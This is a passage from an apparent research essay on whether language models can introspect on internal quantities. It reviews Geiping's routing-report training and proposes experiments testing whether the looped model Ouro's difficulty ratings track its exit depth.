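Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report internal quantities with definite correct values. His main example is routing in a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. Like an exit depth, this selection is made token by token and does not appear in the text. He also asked for the entropy of a prediction and for its decision depth, the earliest layer from which the final top prediction stays unchanged. Asking for decision depth is the closest existing analogue of asking a looped model when it stopped.

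Training changes a model's weights, which changes the right answers about its state. A model trained on old answers would have to guess them from context, because they would no longer describe its state. Geiping therefore took each label from the same run of the model that he was training on. He also kept a running table of the most common answer for each token and question, and gave an example a tenth of the usual weight when the table already predicted its label, so training mainly rewarded information that a lookup table could not supply.

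The models learned to answer most types of question, but they could not learn to report how much of the routing weight went to the top expert. When the right answer changed during training, the trained models mostly gave the current answer.

Two further tests examined what the reports depended on. The first used near-ties between two experts, where tiny rounding differences can change which one the router selects even though the text is the same. The trained model named one of the two, but its choice between them was effectively a guess. It may have estimated the router's preference from the hidden state without access to the selection. In the second test, Geiping manually overrode the router. Reports from the models with the second stage of training stayed well above chance, except when a random expert replaced the top one.

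An override changes which expert processes the token, so it affects later states, but changing the gate's bias in Ouro's released code does not. A model trained to report its exit gate would therefore probably resemble the model in the near-tie test, and its reports would reflect the state used to make the decision but not the decision itself.

### An experiment on Ouro

A test on a looped model needs to show how closely an outside reader could match the model's difficulty ratings, and whether those ratings change when only the computation changes.

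For the first part, an experimenter gives Ouro questions with fixed answer texts and records the average depth at which its gate would exit over each answer. Ouro then rates how hard it found the question from 1 to 9, starting its response with the rating. The experimenter averages the nine digits, weighted by the probability Ouro assigns to each, which can detect small shifts. Another model rates the same text.

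Both ratings will probably correlate with exit depth, because some questions look hard. The useful quantity is the correlation that remains between Ouro's rating and the exit depth after removing what the observer's rating predicts:

r = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between Ouro's rating and its exit depth, r₂ is the correlation between the observer's rating and that depth, and r₃ is the correlation between the two ratings. Suppose r₂ is 0.5 and r₃ is 0.9. If r₁ is also 0.5, the partial correlation between Ouro's rating and its exit depth, controlling for the observer's rating, is only 0.13, which suggests that Ouro's rating is based mostly on the text. If r₁ is 0.6, the partial correlation rises to about 0.40.

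That remainder would not prove access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that one model may predict its own outputs better than another does simply because the two differ, for example in training data. A better text-only observer would also shrink the remainder, so the observers should include a strong model and a classifier trained to predict Ouro's exit depth from text. A second copy of Ouro would not be a text-only observer in this part, because it would recompute much the same hidden states as it read the text.

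The second part avoids these problems by holding the text fixed and forcing the exit depth. The experimenter runs the answer tokens for two, four or six loops, but always uses four loops for the question and the rating request. To do this, the experimenter must change the released code to keep only the cache entries from each token's last loop. Zhu and colleagues tried that change at four loops, and it barely affected Ouro's GSM8K score. The runs then differ only in the stored states for the answer, so an observer who sees only the text must give the same rating every time.

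| What Ouro's rating follows | Two loops | Four loops | Six loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and answer text | Same | Same | Same |
| The number of loops | Lower | Middle | Higher |
| Lack of confidence in the answer | Higher | Middle | Lower |
| An unusual internal state | Higher | Lower | Higher |

The third row reflects the effect of extra loops on confidence. *SanSi* (2026) presents a looped model that makes decisions with explicit probabilities. It reports that extra loops raised the model's average confidence by about 0.10 when it was right (to 0.869) and by about 0.09 when it was wrong (to 0.660). If Ouro behaves similarly, extra loops could make a question seem easier, which would work against any effect of the loop count and might cancel it. The experimenter can reduce this problem by choosing questions on which the answer's probabilities hardly change after the second loop.

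If the ratings rose steadily with the number of loops, that would be evidence that Ouro has access to its exit depth. If they stayed the same at every depth and agreed with the observer's, they would be estimates based on the question. High ratings at two and six loops but not at four would suggest that Ouro is sensitive to unusual states in the way Singh and colleagues describe.

Two controls would make a rise more convincing. In the first, the answer always runs for four loops, but the experimenter adds enough noise to its stored states to disturb Ouro's output as much as a forced depth does. In the second, Ouro rates something irrelevant, such as how formal the question is. If this rating also rises, the manipulation has probably just pushed the model towards higher numbers.

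Even then, the result would be about exit depth, not the gate's value. To test the gate, the experimenter can change its bias while holding the depth at four loops. With Ouro's design, the rating should stay the same, and any change would suggest a mistake in the set-up. To address Lindsey's last criterion, the experimenter can make the model answer two questions at different depths and ask which took more work, varying the order. A direct push towards the word "hard" would not easily explain a correct choice.

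### What fine-tuning on the gate's value would show

Without fine-tuning, Ouro could fail all of these tests simply because its training never connected gate values with words. The next step is to fine-tune it to state the gate's value at a given token, with current labels and a lookup table as in Geiping's method. Ferrara's work suggests this could succeed. After fine-tuning, one of the models that had performed at chance correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, even though its training had not included those alterations.

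Success would show that later tokens can recover the gate's value and that the model can express it. It would not show that the model could do so before training, because, as Singh and colleagues note, fine-tuning may install a mechanism for the task. But training may also draw on a signal the model already has. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes calibration training that lowered models' stated confidence in wrong answers without reducing accuracy, and its analysis suggests that the training improved how the models put an existing signal into words. For Ouro, an experimenter could train only on numerical gate values and then ask, in words that did not appear in training, whether a question was hard, since a good answer would be more informative than another correct number.

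Accurate reports after fine-tuning also would not show that the model reads the gate's value. If an engineer changed the gate's bias, a fine-tuned Ouro would presumably keep reporting the old value, because it had learned to repeat the gate's original calculation on the same states. Only a model designed to feed the gate's value into later computation could report the new value without further training. A text-only model fine-tuned on the same labels would be a useful control, since Kirin's results suggest that it might do nearly as well.

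An accurate report of the number would not settle whether the model has a metacognitive representation. Singh and colleagues compare such a report to sentiment analysis, where a model's verdict also comes from its hidden states but nobody calls it introspection. They would give more weight to a signal that later processes use as information about the model's own processing. For example, Ouro might begin to check its work or hedge its answer when the gate's values indicated unfinished computation, even though it had been rewarded only for reporting the number.
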